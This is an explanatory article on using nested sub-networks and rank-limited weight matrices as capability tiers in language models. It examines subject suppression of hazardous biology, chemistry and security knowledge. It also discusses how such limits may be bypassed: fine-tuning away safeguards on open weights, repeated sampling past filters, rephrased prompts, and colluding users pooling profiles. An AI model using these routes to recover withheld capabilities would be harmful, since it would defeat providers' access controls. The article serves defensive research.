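# Nested sub-networks as access tiers, and whether fine-tuning recovers what they withhold

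## What are nested sub-networks, and why might they serve as access tiers?

A nested sub-network is a smaller working neural network whose parameters are a subset of a larger network's parameters. Anyone who has the large network can run the small one by leaving out the other parameters. They can also share a copy of the small network on its own, which is called a slice. Developers build networks this way to save money, since one training run yields both a model for a phone and a model for a server. A developer could also use this structure to control access by giving the public only a small inner network and keeping the full one for people it has vetted. Each size would then be an access tier, meaning the level of capability that a given class of user may obtain.

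A language model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model has from hundreds of millions to more than a trillion of them, arranged in matrices. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) by passing lists of numbers through those matrices, layer after layer. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer has two parts. The first, attention, carries information between positions in the text. The second, usually called a feed-forward layer, then works on each position separately. One matrix turns the position's list into the values of several thousand "neurons", a simple function adjusts each value, and another matrix turns these values back into a list of the original length. Most nesting happens among these neurons.

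Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small dataset. For example, a company might fine-tune a general model on its own support tickets. Fine-tuning can also make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, or add an ability that the developer left out, so it matters who can do it.

### Query access and weight access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of ways to share a model, from systems that nobody outside the company can use to weights that anybody can download. In the middle are chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs), through which customers use models such as Anthropic's Claude 4. These give query access, meaning the user sends inputs and sees outputs while the provider keeps the weights. Open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 give weight access, so users can inspect, run and retrain them on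 their own machines. Fine-tuning through an API, which OpenAI offers for GPT-5, falls between query and weight access because it gives customers some of the power to retrain the model without holding its weights.

According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a provider that grants only query access can still update the safety filters, monitor use, cut off a customer, or shut the whole system down. Once someone downloads the model, the developer can do none of these things to that copy and may not even know it exists.

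*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. It also holds that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that protections against tampering can at best make this onerous. If that is right, the security of a restriction on a downloadable model is a matter of degree, best measured by how much data and computing it takes to remove the restriction.

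### How nesting works

Researchers at Google DeepMind and three American universities described the basic design in *MatFormer* (2023), short for Matryoshka Transformer, after the Russian dolls. They define several versions of each transformer block,

T₁ ⊂ T₂ ⊂ … ⊂ T_g,

where the parameters of each version are contained in the next, and g is the number of sizes. The versions differ only in how many feed-forward neurons they use. If the full layer has d_ff neurons, the designer picks numbers m₁ < m₂ < … < m_g = d_ff, and version Tᵢ keeps the first mᵢ neurons. Written out for an input x, the feed-forward layer of Tᵢ computes

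Tᵢ(x) = σ(x · W₁[0:mᵢ]ᵀ) · W₂[0:mᵢ],

where W₁ and W₂ are the layer's two matrices, [0:mᵢ] means "only the first mᵢ rows", and σ is the simple function applied to each neuron. The list of numbers that goes in and the list that comes out have the same length whichever version runs, so the attention parts and the neighbouring layers fit without any change. Stacking Tᵢ in every layer gives a complete small model.

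The largest language model in the *MatFormer* experiments has 16 layers, represents each position by 1,536 numbers, and has 6,144 neurons in each full feed-forward layer. Each neuron has one row of W₁ and one row of W₂, or 2 × 1,536 = 3,072 parameters. A full layer has 6,144 × 3,072 ≈ 18.9 million feed-forward parameters, and the 16 layers together have about 302 million. The four nested sizes keep an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the neurons.

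| Sub-model | Neurons kept per layer | Feed-forward parameters | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 768 | 38 million | 582 million |
| M | 1,536 | 75 million | 620 million |
| L | 3,072 | 151 million | 696 million |
| XL | 6,144 | 302 million | 850 million |

The smallest model, S, has one in eight of the feed-forward neurons but about 68% of the parameters. All four sizes share the attention matrices and the large tables that translate tokens into numbers and back, and in a model this small, these contain more parameters than the feed-forward layers. Someone who received just the S slice would lack only 5,376 feed-forward neurons in each layer, which hold about 264 million parameters in total.

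Cutting down an ordinary network like this would normally damage it seriously, because ordinary training doesn't put the useful neurons first. At each training step, *MatFormer* picks one of the four sizes at random, runs only that size on a batch of text, and adjusts only the parameters it used. The first 768 neurons are therefore trained at every step, while the last 3,072 are trained only when the full size is picked. Over many steps, the early neurons come to work without the later ones, and the later ones come to add to what the early ones do. If each size gets the same amount of text, the parameters in S are trained on all four portions, those added by M on three, those added by L on two, and the outermost neurons on one.

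The four trained sizes can also be combined into models of other sizes. Every version of a block accepts the same inputs, so one can use the M version in some layers and the L version in the rest. With four versions and 16 layers, there are 4¹⁶ combinations, over four billion. *MatFormer* reports that combinations whose sizes rise gradually from the early layers to the late ones perform about as well as their size would predict. These extra models need no further training, as the paper points out, but training the four main sizes together took as long as training four separate models.

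### Nested models in public use

Google brought the design to a widely available product in 2025 with Gemma 3n, a family of open-weight models for phones and laptops that comes in two sizes, E2B and E4B. The names refer to "effective" parameters, the roughly 2 and 4 billion that must sit in fast memory, out of totals of 5 and 8 billion. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* states that E4B contains the parameters of E2B, and that the inner model can run without activating the rest. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) explains that Google trained the two together. Google also published a tool that lets developers cut models of intermediate size out of E4B by setting each layer's feed-forward width between 8,192 and 16,384 neurons and skipping some layers.

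Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA showed in *Nemotron Elastic* that nesting can be added to a model that has already been trained. They started with a 12-billion-parameter reasoning model and put a 9-billion and a 6-billion model inside it. They first sorted the model's components (neurons, attention heads, whole layers and so on) by how much each contributed, with the most important first. Then they trained all three sizes in a single run to reproduce the original model's output, a technique called distillation. A small auxiliary network, trained alongside them, learned how many components of each kind each size should keep. Training took 110 billion tokens of text. They estimate that deriving the two smaller models separately, using the best earlier compression method, would have taken 750 billion.

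In *Star Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026), from the same group, did this to a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the feed-forward blocks run for each token. The resulting model contains a 23-billion-parameter and a 12-billion-parameter model.

All of these are efficiency projects. Google and NVIDIA discuss memory, speed and training cost, and neither proposes keeping the larger model from anyone. Google offers E4B for download next to E2B. NVIDIA put the Nemotron Elastic models on the public repository Hugging Face, and its released Star Elastic checkpoints contain the whole family, from 12 to 30 billion parameters. Developers have a good deal of practical experience with nested models, but not yet with using them to withhold something.

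### How nested models compare with separate ones

Nesting mostly does not degrade the small or large models, which matters because a degraded model would make a poor product. In the *MatFormer* experiments, nested models matched or beat separately trained models of the same size on prediction error and 25 English-language tests, and the smallest sizes gained most. But the small nested models had also trained on up to four times as much text as the separately trained ones, without increasing the project's total compute, so the result does not isolate the effect of nesting.

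Godey and Artzi (2026) ran a closer comparison in *Matryoshka Language Model Suites*. They trained models of 500 million, 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters twice, once nested and once as three independent models, on the same 35 billion tokens. The smallest nested model is a complete 24-layer network. Its output feeds ten more, wider layers to make the middle model, and another five make the largest. At every size, the nested and independent models were within half a point of each other in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, and the nested suite used 36% less compute. The comparison still favored the smaller nested models somewhat, because they trained partly on the largest model's predictions and the independent ones did not.

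For NVIDIA's models, the closest comparisons are a 9-billion-parameter model that the company had compressed separately from the same parent, and the 12-billion-parameter parent. The table gives average scores. The two studies used different tests, so only the two scores in the same row can be compared.

| Size | Nested | Separate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 46.5 | 47.0 | Godey and Artzi |
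| 1.5 billion | 52.2 | 52.4 | Godey and Artzi |
| 3 billion | 53.3 | 53.5 | Godey and Artzi |
| 9 billion | 75.95 | 75.99 | Taghibakhshi and colleagues |
| 12 billion | 77.41 | 77.38 | Taghibakhshi and colleagues |

Star Elastic provides less evidence. It claims in its abstract that every nested model matches or outperforms independently trained baselines of comparable size, but according to a footnote, nobody trained the 12-billion-parameter and 23-billion-parameter models on their own. The paper instead compares them with the parent model and another developer's 30-billion-parameter model.

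The sizes compete with one another during training. Nemotron Elastic reports that its largest model, with 12 billion parameters, scored 72.3 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition when all three sizes got an equal share of the long-text training, and 75.8 when the largest got half. A provider using nested tiers would have to watch this balance, since a bad one would give the trusted users at the top a weaker model.

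### From model sizes to access tiers

The security idea behind access tiers is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder described it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which examined how a computer shared by many people can protect stored information from unauthorised use or change. Under this principle, which Levchenko (2017) reprints in *Principles* for a university security course, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error. The principle also leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege.

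Language models mostly do not follow the principle of least privilege. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, point out that a provider typically sends every user and every request to the same weights, and relies on refusal training and filters to hold back what a given user should not have. They object that the capability is still in the weights, where some prompt may bring it out. Applying least privilege to a neural network is not straightforward, because the network does not store its knowledge of a subject such as virology in a separate file that an administrator could lock, as in an operating system. Rauba and colleagues instead define privilege as the internal computation that the model can reach while it handles a request. Lowering the privilege gives the user a weaker model, whereas a filter gives them a strong model with some of its answers removed.

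A nested network fits this definition well. The provider stores one set of weights, decides how far to trust each user, and runs as much of the network as that user's tier allows. (The version that Rauba and colleagues built nests the rank of the weight matrices, the number of independent directions each can write to, and leaves the count of neurons alone.)

Rauba and colleagues dismiss the obvious alternative, a separate model for each class of user, as too expensive. Nesting does save a lot of memory. The three Star Elastic models fit in 58.9 gigabytes together, against an estimated 126.1 for three separate ones. The savings in training range from nothing, for the four main sizes of *MatFormer*, to 36% for Godey and Artzi's suite and more for NVIDIA's method. Nesting helps most when a provider adds a tier later. *MatFormer* estimates that training a 40-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from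 scratch would take 4.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, whereas a nested 70-billion model would already contain a model of that size. Still, developers routinely train families of three or four sizes separately, so a provider that wanted only three or four tiers could manage without nesting. The economic case is strongest for many tiers, or for tiers that change from one request to the next.

All of this assumes that users can only query the model. A user who holds the full network's weights can choose the highest tier, because the tiers are only settings. Rauba and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning, and perhaps clever prompting, may bring suppressed capabilities back. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026), which extends their system to several classes of user, gives those users query access only, on the grounds that the gating does not withstand changes to the weights. Someone who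 is given only a slice of the network never receives the outer parameters, so they have no higher setting to choose, but they can train the slice further.

### Limiting everything or limiting one subject

In both NVIDIA families, the smallest model scored below the largest on every test reported, but the gap varied widely. Going from 12 to 6 billion parameters lowered the Nemotron Elastic model's score by 1.2 points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems on which both sizes score near the maximum, and by 9.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The smaller model does nearly as well on tests that are easy for the larger one, so reducing size seems to limit the difficulty of the problems a model can solve more than the subjects it can handle.

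Shrinking a model is a poorly targeted way to prevent misuse. Worries about misuse usually concern particular subjects, and the motivating example in *No More, No Less* is advice on biological weapons. Cutting the Star Elastic model from 30 to 12 billion parameters lowered its GPQA score from 72.1 to 57.4, so the small model still answered more than half of the graduate-level science questions correctly. The largest fall on any test, from 43.3 to 24.7, was on simulated customer-service work for an airline. A provider using these models as access tiers would therefore have weakened a harmless customer-service ability more than the ability to answer science questions.

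To restrict a subject, a provider finds the parts of the network that the subject depends on and limits those, leaving the rest at full strength. Rauba and colleagues report doing this for chemistry, and for chemistry and biology together, in a model with half a billion parameters, with limited damage to other subjects. This is much harder than cutting by size, which shortens every layer and requires no knowledge of what the neurons do. A subject tier depends on how accurately the provider has located the subject in the network, and school-style chemistry questions are an imperfect guide to what a misuser would want to know. General tiers avoid that problem, but they make the model worse for everyone below the top tier.

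## How can a provider lower a model's capability for a single request?

A provider that keeps the weights can weaken a model for one request by skipping part of its computation, then restore that part for the next request. Rauba and colleagues built a system that does this, called Nested Least-Privilege Networks. Its mechanism comes from *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models* (Rauba and van der Schaar, 2025), which aimed for one model that could use less computation on easy questions or a low battery and run at full strength for tasks such as medical diagnosis. That paper's design, the Nested Subspace Network, lowers the rank of the weight matrices instead of dropping neurons as *MatFormer* does. Every matrix keeps its outer dimensions, so a provider can add the mechanism to a model that somebody else has already trained.

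### Splitting a matrix into levels

An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. The method replaces W with a product of two matrices, BA. First A turns the input into a list of intermediate numbers, then B turns that list into the output. At privilege level g, the model uses only the first g rows of A and the first g columns of B:

W(g) = B_g A_g = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g,

where aᵢ is the i-th row of A and bᵢ is the i-th column of B. Each term reads one number from the input (aᵢ times x) and writes it to the output in one direction (bᵢ). Level g therefore allows g directions.

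For example, let W be the two-by-two matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Then W = BA, where A has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and B has the columns (2, 2) and (1, −1). The first term adds the two input numbers and multiplies (2, 2) by the sum. The second subtracts the second number from the first and multiplies (1, −1) by the difference. Level 2 uses both terms and reproduces W exactly. Level 1 uses only the first term, so both rows of W(1) are (2, 2).

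| Input | Output at level 2 | Output at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |

At level 1, the two output numbers are always equal. The first two inputs also give the same output, so a later layer that received only this output would compute the same result for both inputs.

The possible outputs at level 1 form a line that lies within the plane level 2 covers. The same nesting holds for larger matrices. An output at level g is a combination of the first g columns of B, which is also a combination of the first g + 1 columns with a coefficient of zero on the last. Rauba and van der Schaar require the rows of A to be independent. If two rows were identical, adding the second term would only change the line's direction, and the layer could lose outputs it had before. They report that dependent rows are extremely rare in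 practice.

Prompting cannot get around the restriction on a layer, because a prompt changes x, and no value of x makes the layer write in a direction that the level excludes. A different prompt may still get around a refusal, since the model computes the refusal from the prompt.

But the guarantee covers the outputs of single layers, and a provider cares about what the whole model can do. After training, each level computes one fixed function, and level 2's outputs are different from level 1's but not necessarily better. *Capability-Gated Language Models* tested this by lowering one matrix at a time in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and measuring accuracy on several groups of questions. In 383 of 2,016 measurements, the lower level raised accuracy, by up to 4.3 percentage points. Many of these increases may be noise, but they mean a provider has to measure what each level withholds instead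 of inferring it from the rank.

### Training every level to work

To convert an existing model, the provider must first find B and A for each matrix. Rauba and colleagues use singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of one-direction terms, sorted from strongest to weakest. SVD gives W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths. Setting B = U√Σ and A = √ΣVᵀ splits each strength equally between the two factors. In the example above, SVD would find the same two terms, with strengths of 4 for the sum and 2 for the difference. If the provider keeps all the terms, the converted model computes exactly what the original did.

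Simply dropping the weakest terms when a request calls for a lower level degrades the model too quickly. When Rauba and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, small open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, the models' ability to predict text collapsed well before the rank became low. SVD sorts the terms by how strongly they act on inputs in general, which is a poor guide to how much the rest of the network depends on them. The original training never penalized the network for relying on weak terms, because they were always present. The small errors in each layer also feed into the next.

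Rauba and van der Schaar measured the same failure in a small image classifier. When they trained it only at its highest rank, it got 87% of test images right at that rank but averaged 48% when cut down to lower ranks. When they trained it at the highest rank and a randomly chosen lower rank together, the lower ranks averaged 79% and the highest reached 88%. Ranks they never trained averaged 81%, so a provider can also use ranks between the trained ones.

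Nested Least-Privilege Networks use this two-rank training. Each step runs the same batch of text through the model twice, once at the full level r_max and once at a lower level g drawn at random. It then adjusts B and A to reduce a weighted sum of the two prediction errors, L(r_max) and L(g):

L_total = [e^(−s_max) · L(r_max) + s_max] + [e^(−s_g) · L(g) + s_g].

Each level has its own number s, which training also adjusts. The factor e^(−s) weights that level's error, and the added s keeps training from shrinking the weight to zero. For a fixed error L, the best s is log L, which makes the weight 1/L. If the full level had an error of 2 and the low level an error of 4, the weights would settle at 1/2 and 1/4, and each weighted error would be 1. Without these weights, the low levels would dominate training because their errors are always larger, and this could damage the full model.

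After such training on a general collection of text, both small language models predicted text about as well at most levels as at the full level, and did worse only at the lowest. Rauba and van der Schaar estimate that a training step takes up to about twice as much computation as in an ordinary network. Running the factored model saves arithmetic only below a certain rank, which is 1,638 for a 2,048-by-8,192 matrix. At the full rank of 2,048, the two factors need 25% more arithmetic than the original matrix.

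This training is awkward for access control because it rewards each low level for predicting all of the text as well as it can, including any passages on subjects the provider would like to withhold. A low level is therefore the best general model that fits into the rank, and it lacks whatever did not fit.

### Deciding the level for each request

Rauba and colleagues divide a deployed system into three parts: signals, an allocator and an enforcer. Signals are what the provider can observe about a request, such as the prompt, the user's role or an estimate of risk. The allocator is a rule that turns the signals into a level g. The enforcer applies that level inside the model, here by cutting B and A. Because the allocator is separate from the enforcer, a provider can change the rule without changing the weights.

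They state the allocator's task as an optimization. If g(x) is the level it chooses for request x, it should

minimize the average of g(x), subject to average accuracy ≥ u₀,

where u₀ is the accuracy that the provider requires. With u₀ at 90%, the best allocator gets nine answers in ten right while using as little rank as possible.

To test this, they used problems of known difficulty. In the main task, a model judges whether the brackets in a string all close correctly. Difficulty runs from 1, where a string might be a single pair, to 10, where it is long and deeply nested. They trained Pythia-1B, an open research model with a billion parameters, on this task at many levels. Lowering the rank hardly affected performance on easy strings and hurt it most on hard ones, so an allocator can give easy requests a low level.

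They compared five allocators at accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. Two are baselines, one that always uses the full level of 2,048 and one that always uses the minimum of 128. A third, the static policy, finds the lowest single level that meets the target on a validation set and uses it for every request. The other two start each request at the minimum and compute the model's uncertainty, defined as one minus the probability of its most probable answer. If this exceeds a threshold, the incremental policy moves up one level and tries again, while the jump policy goes straight to the full level. The table gives results for Pythia-1B, averaged over the three targets, on the brackets task and on a second task, finding a short string inside a longer one.

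| Policy | Brackets: accuracy | Brackets: average level | Substring: accuracy | Substring: average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always full | 99% | 2,048 | 100% | 2,048 |
| Always minimum | 87% | 128 | 76% | 128 |
| Static | 91% | 469 | 92% | 597 |
| Incremental | 90% | 240 | 89% | 291 |
| Jump | 90% | 315 | 90% | 859 |

On both tasks, the incremental policy used about half the rank of the static one and lost one to three points of accuracy. It runs the model repeatedly on uncertain requests, whereas the jump policy runs it at most twice. On the bracket task, the minimum level alone meets the 80% target, so the choice of policy matters only at 90% and 95%.

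The five policies save rank, but they are much less convincing as access control because none of them are based on who is asking or whether the request is dangerous. The incremental and jump policies raise the level when the model's uncertainty is high, so a hard question about pathogens would get more of the model than an easy one. A provider worried about misuse would need a rule based on identity or risk, with a maximum level that no prompt can raise. Rauba and colleagues allow for such limits in their scheme but did not test any.

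The results for Llama-3.2-1B show that rank is a poor measure of restriction on easy tasks. At its minimum level, also 128 out of 2,048, this model still scored between 96% and 98% on all three tasks (the third was comparing the lengths of two strings). A provider who set that level would have removed 94% of the rank but almost none of the model's ability on these tasks. Rauba and colleagues call rank a proxy and assume no fixed relation between a rank and a particular ability. A target stated as average rank could therefore make a deployment look far more restricted than it is.

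### Suppressing one subject

Setting a single level for the whole model limits how difficult a task it can handle, as cutting by size does. To limit the model's ability in a particular subject, a provider needs to set a separate level for each matrix. Rauba and colleagues replaced the feed-forward matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B with factored ones and trained them on about a billion tokens of general text. They then lowered the rank of one matrix at a time, from the full 896 to values between 716 and 44, and tested the model on exam questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Most single cuts had no statistically significant effect, but a few lowered the score in only one or two subjects. The strongest and most persistent effects came from cutting the last matrix in a feed-forward layer, whose output is added to the values passed to later layers.

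From these measurements, they made a shortlist of up to 20 matrices where a cut cost the target subject at least one percentage point on average and the other subjects no more than one. A search then combined the cuts, adding one at a time and keeping the eight best combinations at each step, up to nine cuts deep. It scored each combination by

(average accuracy on subjects to keep) − 2 × (average accuracy on subjects to suppress) − penalty,

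where the penalty is 100 times any loss beyond one point in a subject to keep. An extra point of loss in physics, say, costs as much as the search could gain by lowering chemistry by 50 points. This makes the search very reluctant to damage other subjects, at least on the questions it sees.

This search produced the chemistry and the chemistry-and-biology restrictions. Rauba and colleagues report in their main discussion that these restrictions caused "no degradation in other performance metrics", but they mention limited collateral damage in their abstract and appendix. The second description is more plausible, since the search allows a loss of one point per subject.

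A more serious worry is that the search tries many combinations and keeps the one with the best score, which will be partly luck. The description of the search mentions no separate questions for checking the chosen combination. *Capability-Gated Language Models*, which shares an author with the original work, did this check on the larger Qwen3-1.7B. It split every set of questions in half, searched on one half and measured the chosen cuts once on the other. The questions to suppress covered hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security.

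| Subject | Fall in accuracy, search half | Fall in accuracy, held-out half | Full model's lead over guessing, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 points | 3.8 points | 40.1 points |
| Chemistry | 16.0 points | 5.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Computer security | 3.4 points | −1.0 points | 16.6 points |

The biology cuts thus removed less than a tenth of the model's above-chance accuracy on hazardous biology, and the security cuts removed nothing. On the search half, the biology and chemistry cuts had seemed to slightly improve the model's scores on college biology, chemistry and computer science. On the held-out half, they lowered those scores by 1.7 and 2.3 points respectively, and each also lowered scores on unrelated subjects such as philosophy and history by 2.9 points. The biology cuts therefore hurt ordinary subjects almost as much as hazardous biology.

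These figures come from cuts limited to raising perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 10%, so that the model stayed fluent. The security cuts slightly exceeded that limit, at 12%. Deeper cuts could suppress more of a subject but would do more damage to the model's other abilities. At this scale, the method can weaken a model's knowledge of a subject, but nobody has used it to remove a hazardous subject while keeping the model good at everything else.

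### Whether low rank removes an ability or hides it

The main advantage claimed for the method is that it restricts what the model computes, whereas refusal training and filters restrict only what it outputs. Rauba and colleagues support this claim partly with an argument about repeated sampling. If a safeguarded model gives a forbidden answer with probability p, someone who asks n times gets it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, someone who asks a thousand times has about a 63% chance of getting the answer. They conclude that a filter can always let a forbidden answer through, and that repeated queries or clever prompts cannot recover an ability that a low level excludes.

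The formula also applies to the low level. A language model at any rank gives every possible next token some probability, so p is never zero. A lower rank can make p much smaller for a long and exact answer, because a model that lacks the knowledge has to pick the right token by chance at every step. Whether it does so depends on whether the ability needed the missing directions, which has to be tested by experiment.

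Rauba and colleagues ran a test on Pythia-1B with the bracket task. They prompted the model to refuse and write a poem about the moon instead of answering. They then trained a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to find the correct answer in the final layer. At ranks of 512 and above, the accuracy of the model's output fell to near chance, but the probe was almost as accurate as the model had been with an ordinary prompt, so the model had computed the answer but did not output it. At ranks of 64 and below, the model failed even with the ordinary prompt, and the probe failed too. They take this as confirmation that low rank removes the capacity itself.

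That is a fair reading for this task and these very low ranks, but the experiment doesn't support the claim much beyond them. The minimum level in the allocation experiments was 128, at which the same kind of model still classified 87% of the bracket strings correctly, so the probe failed only at levels lower than those policies would have used. The experiment also lowered the rank throughout the model, while subject suppression lowers it in only a few matrices. And a linear probe on the last layer can miss information stored in earlier layers or in a more complicated form.

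*Capability-Gated Language Models* again provides the better evidence on whether subject suppression removes knowledge or only hides it. If the cuts only hid the answers, a probe would still find them after the model stopped giving them, leaving a gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's. The study measured how large this gap could get by scrambling the full model's answer letters at the very end, which leaves all the knowledge in place. On held-out questions, the gap was 13% of this maximum for the biology cuts and 7% for the chemistry cuts, although the chemistry probe was weak even on the uncut model. The probe's accuracy therefore fell nearly as far as the model's, which supports the claim that the cuts removed the knowledge behind the few points of accuracy the model lost.

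Most of the knowledge stayed in the network, and probes placed after each layer still detected it after every cut and at the end. The knowledge can survive because the method doesn't change the attention parts, each layer adds its result to a running total that also includes the results of earlier layers, and the network may store the same knowledge in several places. Rauba and colleagues concede that lowering the rank at one layer may not entirely remove an ability.

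The earlier paper claims that clever prompts cannot recover a suppressed ability, but it also warns that they might. The warning deserves more weight, because exam questions in a fixed format measure only how a model responds when asked plainly. A determined user would rephrase, supply hints and break a problem into easier parts, and the later study did not test such users either. A prompt cannot restore the missing directions, but it may help the model reach the answer without them.

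Fine-tuning changes B and A themselves, and the provider can protect against it only by not releasing the weights. The server still holds every direction that a low level leaves out, so the provider can lift the restriction on the next request.

The method also carries a political risk. Users may have no way to know that the provider chose to give them a worse answer, whereas a filter that blocks an answer usually leaves a visible refusal. Rauba and colleagues warn that the same controls could serve "opaque censorship, discriminatory access tiers, or selective information suppression". They ask anyone who deploys the controls to disclose their use, monitor them, have outsiders attack them, and check how the restrictions affect different groups of users.

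## Can one set of weights hold different users to different limits?

A provider can also set limits by user instead of by request. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata develop this idea, which they call capability-gated deployment, in *Capability-Gated Language Models* (September 2026). Safeguards usually apply to everyone, so a model that refuses questions about pathogens refuses a vetted vaccine researcher as well as an anonymous stranger. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues call a separate model for each group the gold standard. Like Rauba and colleagues, they consider this too expensive, so they propose removable modules instead.

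Vanagas and colleagues keep a single model and give each user a profile, a fixed list of ranks for the feed-forward matrices. Qwen3-1.7B has 84 of these matrices, and the provider can set each one to any of ten ranks, so there are 10⁸⁴ possible profiles. For each request, a gateway checks who sent it, looks up their profile and runs the model at those ranks. A hard question cannot raise the ranks, although it could under the uncertainty-based policies that Rauba and colleagues tested.

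The training differs slightly from theirs, which lowers every matrix to the same random rank. A profile lowers only a few matrices, so Vanagas and colleagues spend about half of the training steps lowering one to three random matrices, each to its own rank. The training took 23 hours on one data-center GPU. A provider trains the model once and then only has to search for a new profile for each new kind of user.

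They searched for profiles that suppress hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. They used the WMDP benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions (1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on security) are a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The profiles had to preserve knowledge of three related college subjects (biology, chemistry and computer science) and four unrelated ones, such as philosophy and international law. They then repeated the procedure, including the separate search and held-out halves, on another open model, SmolLM2-1.7B.

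The search rewards a profile for lowering accuracy on a hazardous subject, but only down to 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. A model that scores well below 25% must still recognize the right answer to avoid it, so rewarding lower scores would favor profiles that hide knowledge over those that remove it.

### Combining profiles

Vanagas and colleagues combine profiles using two operations from lattice theory, which Denning applied to computer security in 1976. The meet of two profiles takes the lower rank at each site and represents one user whom the provider has placed under both restrictions. The join takes the higher rank at each site and represents what two users can reach together by sharing their answers. The following example has two sites and a full rank of 10.

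| Setting | Rank at site 1 | Rank at site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 10 |
| Biology profile | 4 | 10 |
| Chemistry profile | 7 | 5 |
| Meet | 4 | 5 |
| Join | 7 | 10 |

If the chemistry profile had left site 1 at 10, the join would be the full model. Three of the four joins in Qwen3-1.7B were the full model because the profiles lowered different sites. A full-model join does no harm when one user lacks permission only for biology and the other only for chemistry, since each could ask the other anyway.

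Collusion matters more when neither user is allowed access to biology. If the provider runs a separate search for each user, one profile might lower only site 1 and the other only site 2. Each profile might suppress biology on its own, but their join is the full model. The provider can prevent this by using the same biology ranks for everyone it bars from biology. For example, if none of these users has more than rank 4 at site 1, their join also has at most rank 4 there.

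The join is only a rough guide to what colluders can do. *Capability-Gated Language Models* proves that they can match their best member on any subject by passing each question to whoever answers that subject best. They cannot run the model at the joined setting, because they only see outputs, but they can check and combine partial answers, which a comparison of ranks doesn't capture.

### Whether restrictions hold when combined

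A user under two restrictions should not regain a subject that one of them withholds. The argument that this cannot happen rests on one assumption, that raising a rank never lowers accuracy. The meet of profiles p and q is at or below each of them at every site, so its accuracy A on any subject satisfies

A(meet of p and q) ≤ min(A(p), A(q)).

If a user gets 30% of biology questions right under profile p and 45% under profile q, they get at most 30% right when both apply. So if one profile reduces accuracy on a subject to chance, the provider can't raise it by adding other restrictions.

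The assumption is false for single settings, since a lower rank raised accuracy in 383 measurements. But the argument only needs it to hold between a meet and the profiles it combines, and a small violation there weakens the limit only slightly. If accuracy at the meet can exceed the lower of the two profiles' accuracies by two points, the user in the example gets at most 32% instead of 30%.

Vanagas and colleagues measured these violations by combining 13 profiles into 54 pairs and 24 triples and comparing each combination with its members, for 180 comparisons in all. On the held-out questions, the combination withheld less than the single profile in 35 comparisons, by at most 2.4 points and never significantly. On the half of the questions used for the search, this happened in 102 comparisons, by up to 11 points. That half exaggerates the problem because the search had picked the single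 profiles for their scores on those same questions, so almost any change would make them look worse.

Combining restrictions therefore seems safe on average. However, the theorem guarantees only that combining them preserves existing suppression, and none of these profiles lowered the model's accuracy on any subject to near chance.

### How harmless restrictions do damage together

Useful skills have no such protection. A model picks the answer with the highest score, so it gets a question right as long as the right answer outscores the best wrong one. Suppose that margin is 1.0 on every philosophy question, and two profiles each lower it by 0.6. Either profile alone leaves a margin of 0.4, so the model still answers every question correctly, but both together bring the margin to −0.2, and the model gets every question wrong.

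Combining the two profiles eliminates all accuracy on a philosophy test, although neither profile reduces it alone. The individual losses therefore can't be used to calculate a useful upper bound on the combined loss. A provider has to test every combination it plans to use, or at least measure margins as well as accuracy.

The extreme case is artificial, but milder versions occur in real models. Qwen3-1.7B answered 92 questions on the related college subjects correctly under both the biology profile and the chemistry profile, but got three of them wrong under the meet. The effect was much larger in SmolLM2-1.7B. None of its three profiles alone changed accuracy on the unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points.

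Combining separately chosen profiles also raised perplexity beyond the 10% fluency limit in all 24 runs on Qwen3 and all four on SmolLM2. A single search for all of a user's restrictions found combinations within the limit. But a joint search may choose different biology ranks for a user barred only from biology and one barred from biology and chemistry, which conflicts with the defense against collusion. The provider would have to constrain the search to keep those ranks the same, and nobody has tested how much that would worsen the results.

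### What the profiles withheld

As the earlier comparison showed, the suppression was at most half as large on held-out questions as it was during the search. The full held-out results for Qwen3-1.7B also show that the profiles distinguish poorly between subjects. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points, with negative numbers for a rise.

| Profiles applied | Hazardous biology | Hazardous chemistry | Computer security | Related college subjects | Unrelated subjects | Rise in perplexity |
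|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 9% |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 10% |
| Security | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 | 12% |
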